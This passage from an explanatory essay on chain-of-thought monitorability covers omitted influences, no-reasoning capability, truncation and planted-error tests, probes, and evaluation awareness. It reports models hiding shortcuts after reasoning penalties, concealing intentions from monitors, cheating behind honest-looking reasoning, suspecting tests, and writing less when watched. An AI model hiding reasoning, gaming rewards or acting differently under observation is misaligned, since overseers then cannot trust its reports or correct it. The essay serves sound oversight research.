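AISI ran tests of roughly this kind for *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the paper, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The paper has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

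False alarms add up in the same way. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless paragraph in a thousand, it raises a false alarm on 1% of 10-paragraph chains and 26% of 300-paragraph chains. A monitor may therefore catch more misbehaviour in long chains only because it raises more alarms, so a fair comparison between budgets has to count false alarms as well as catches. AISI revised its monitor for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, then used known cases of cheating to estimate how many the monitor missed. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

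### How much models can do without writing

The argument from necessity weakens as models get better at solving problems without written steps. AISI estimated how hard mathematics problems were by how long a strong student competitor would need to solve them. Before GPT-6 Astra, the models AISI tested could solve problems without written steps if they would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports.

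*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar figure using a wider set of tasks. It estimates that the length of task Astra completes half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

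A person who knew the history of ZIP codes could probably spot the problem with the historian's letter in well under 40 minutes, so Astra might not need any of the text it writes about the letter. That text could still be faithful, but the question's difficulty no longer gives the historian a reason to think so.

OpenAI found in its evaluations that Astra's chains contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's explanation that Astra often writes shorter chains, sometimes nearly empty ones, which omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Shorter chains can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI found lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". A long chain from Astra was generally less useful to a monitor than an equally long one from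 Sol.

Comparing chains of equal length can also mislead. If Astra writes less than Sol on the same task, its 5,000-token chains will tend to come from harder tasks than Sol's, and those tasks may be easier or harder to monitor. An experimenter would have to give one model the same tasks at several effort levels to find out how a larger budget affects monitorability. Raising an existing model's effort level may well make it easier to monitor, even while each new generation becomes harder to monitor at every length.

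In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two proxies for monitorability, a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text before any reasoning training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

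For now, demanding tasks seem to leave traces in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. AISI likewise considers monitoring most useful where the unwanted behaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. Architectures that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words could change this, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned.

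### Text that is there but hard to read

A chain of 16,000 tokens is roughly 12,000 words, or 50 minutes of reading at a normal pace. If the only sign of trouble is in one paragraph out of 200, an overseer who reads 20 paragraphs at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Choosing which parts to read may work better than sampling at random. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that sentences making plans or dealing with uncertainty influence the final answer most.

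The words may not have their usual meanings either. Bronson Schoen, who reads reasoning from frontier models at the safety organisation Apollo Research, noticed that training made certain words much more frequent, including "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade". *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports his estimate that these words have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time, and that the rest of the time nobody can tell what they mean. Schoen attributes this to the lack of any pressure in training towards standard English. A longer chain therefore may not help an overseer understand more of the model's reasoning.

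Customers of commercial models often get only a summary of the reasoning, and sometimes not even that. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks, and long tasks are where an overseer most needs the text.

### Influences the text leaves out

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option when the hint was present, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have included the hint, but the models usually left it out. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those in which the model acknowledged using it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

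This could easily happen to the historian. Suppose the scan of the letter comes with an archivist's note that suggests City Hall. The model might name City Hall and support it with three pages on the size of the town's meeting rooms, even though it would have named a different building without the note. Each statement about the rooms could be true, and more pages like these wouldn't help the historian find out about the note.

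Such omissions matter much more to an overseer when the unmentioned influence is a flaw in a test rather than something harmless, because the chain then reads like an honest solution.

### Cutting chains short and planting mistakes

Experimenters can also change a model's written reasoning to test whether the model uses it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic described two such tests in 2023. In a truncation test, the experimenter forces an answer partway through the chain. If that answer matches the final one, the model may have reached its answer before writing the rest. In an inserted-error test, the experimenter adds a mistake to the chain and lets the model continue. If the final answer doesn't change, the model may not have been using the text. Lanham and colleagues found that reliance on the text varied widely between tasks.

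Both tests are harder to interpret with reasoning models. If reasoning leaks into the answer, as Wu and colleagues observed, a model can seem not to need the rest of its chain when it has written replacement reasoning in its answer. Early forced answers also depend partly on the wording used to force them, so an early answer that differs from the final one isn't clear evidence that the model was still undecided.

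Even after the answer is settled, the later text can still serve as a check. A proofreader who finds no mistakes leaves the page unchanged, but would have changed it if there had been one. To tell checking from padding, an experimenter has to see what happens when there is a mistake to find.

Zhou, Rong and Lin planted false corrections in chains of thought that had already reached the right answer. Most of the model's answers immediately after the planted sentence were wrong, but the reasoning that followed corrected them, and the final answers were almost as accurate as without the false corrections. On the usual reading of an inserted-error test, those final answers would mean that the text had not affected the model's answers, so the test should also check the answer immediately after the error.

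In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's beliefs as it reasoned through logical problems, hoping to separate the parts of the reasoning that influence the answer from those that only sound plausible. An overseer could reasonably start with the passages after which the belief changes. The others may be padding, or checks that found nothing wrong.

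### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look inside the model instead of reading its text. A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to predict something about what a neural network is doing from the numbers inside it. Hu and colleagues' 2026 survey cites probing studies which found that particular layers contain information about whether the model's answer is correct, and that this information is closely related to when the model reflects on its work.

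If a probe could predict the final answer before the model had written any reasoning, the model might seem to have decided in advance. Predicting whether the answer will be correct is weaker evidence, because a probe can do that by recognising hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. A probe that detects only difficulty, and predicts success on every easy question and failure on every hard one, will be correct (95 + 55)/2 = 75% of the time without any information about which answer the model will give. This is a realistic worry, since the survey also reports that models distinguish simple problems from complex ones in their early layers.

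Detecting information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Changing the numbers inside the network and watching the behaviour change is better evidence. Some studies in the survey did this for reflection. They found directions that researchers can adjust to make a model reflect more or less. This supports the idea that reflection has an identifiable cause inside the model, but it doesn't establish that a particular paragraph of reflection describes that cause correctly.

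### Whether length makes an answer more credible

A high effort level usually makes an answer more credible, but if one chain runs longer than others at the same setting, that is no reason to trust its answer more.

Long chains of thought often contain checks of the model's answer, and a reader may find five checks more convincing than one. How much more they should count depends on whether the checks can fail independently. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right before any checking, and a check catches a wrong answer 30% of the time and never rejects a right one. An answer that passes one check is then right 77% of the time (0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7)). An answer that passes five independent checks is right 93% of the time (0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7⁵)). If the five checks repeat the same reasoning, an answer that passes them is still right only 77% of the time.

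Checks within one chain are probably closer to the repeated kind. The survey by Hu and colleagues cites a study that found reflection mostly confirms the model's existing answer. That could mean most of the answers were right. But a model that has overlooked the ZIP code once will probably overlook it again when it rechecks the same argument, because it has assumed throughout that the letter is genuine.

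A reader gains more from claims they can check themselves, such as the date of the first ZIP codes. These claims are useful even if the chain of thought isn't faithful.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers who see signs of cheating in a chain of thought might want to train the model not to write them. Google did something like this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

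According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted those words in the reasoning would have wrongly thought the problem was mostly solved.

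If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by about 10%, far less than the 61% fall in the vocabulary. The model presumably still referred to many of them, but more briefly. The number of shortcuts that a reader of the text could not have noticed roughly quadrupled.

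Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize its models' reasoning.

The earlier *CoT Monitoring* experiments found a similar danger when OpenAI deliberately included a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward. Light optimization made the agents more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

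Training can also have this effect without targeting the content of the chain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models with a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from moving far from its original behaviour. With the penalty, the model learned to cheat while writing as though it were solving the problem, possibly because honest-looking reasoning resembled what it wrote before training and so was penalized less. Developers therefore can't keep a chain faithful just by promising not to penalize bad thoughts.

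An overseer comparing chains of different lengths should consider whether training has made the model less likely to mention its shortcuts. If it has, a longer chain may only describe an honest solution at greater length, even when the model used a shortcut.

### Suspicion of being tested

A chain of thought can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release evaluations, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI calls reasoning about grading or oversight "metagaming", after the term for players using knowledge from outside a game. It has seen metagaming increase in several kinds of evaluation.

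A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and can suspect a test without behaving any differently. But testers can hardly check whether suspicion changes its behaviour when the thought appears in 96% of runs, because only 40 runs out of 1,000 would lack it. If the model behaved badly in 2% of runs when it didn't suspect a test, there would be a 45% chance (0.98^40) of seeing no bad behaviour in those 40. The testers would also have to assume that a model that doesn't write about being tested isn't taking the possibility into account, and the evidence on omitted influences makes that doubtful.

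A model that writes 200 tokens has much less room to mention a suspicion that it is being tested than one that writes 20,000. If such mentions become more common at higher effort, the model may have become more suspicious, or it may only be writing down a suspicion it had at every budget. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in the text as training continues, so a falling rate of mentions could mean that the model still metagames but no longer writes about it.

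In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was reading it, according to 凤凰网科技. An overseer who sees a model's chains of thought get shorter should therefore consider whether the model knows it is being monitored, as well as whether the tasks have become easy for it.

### What a second answer adds to the text

When a short run and a long run give different answers, or an early and a late point in one chain do, the overseer knows there is something to look for. Within a single chain, the overseer can also locate the change by forcing an answer at the midpoint, seeing which half contains the change, and repeating the process in that half. In a chain of 16,000 tokens, five forced answers narrow the search to 500 tokens, which take a minute or two to read. This method finds only one change even if the answer changed several times. An early change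 may also be a product of the forcing.

Those 500 tokens might contain a good reason for the change, such as the date of the first ZIP codes. They might also contain a bad reason, or none. The last case matters because whatever changed the answer isn't in the passage where it should be.

When the short and long answers come from separate runs, the long run's chain can at best explain the long run's answer. It can't explain why the short run answered differently, because the short run was never in the model's context. Comparing many pairs of runs can still reveal a general drift of the kind the Martingale Score measures, whatever the chains contain.

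Agreement between the budgets is weak evidence that a chain is faithful. Suppose the historian asks about the letter many times, with and without the archivist's note, and counts how often the model names City Hall:

| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 80% | 30% |
| High effort | 80% | 30% |

The share is the same at low and high effort, so the historian can see the note's influence only by removing the note, which lowers the share by 50 points at either level. If none of the high-effort chains mention the note, many of them leave out the main reason for their answer. If the high-effort share had been 40% with the note and 30% without it, longer reasoning would have removed most of the note's influence, and the historian would have had a good reason to prefer the long answer even if its chain never mentioned the note.

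The same design could help when a model suspects it is being tested, if testers could remove whatever makes it suspicious and run it again at each budget, but they rarely know what to remove. A model that suspects a test at both low and high effort may behave equally well at both, and testers could not infer from its matching answers what it does when it believes nobody is checking.
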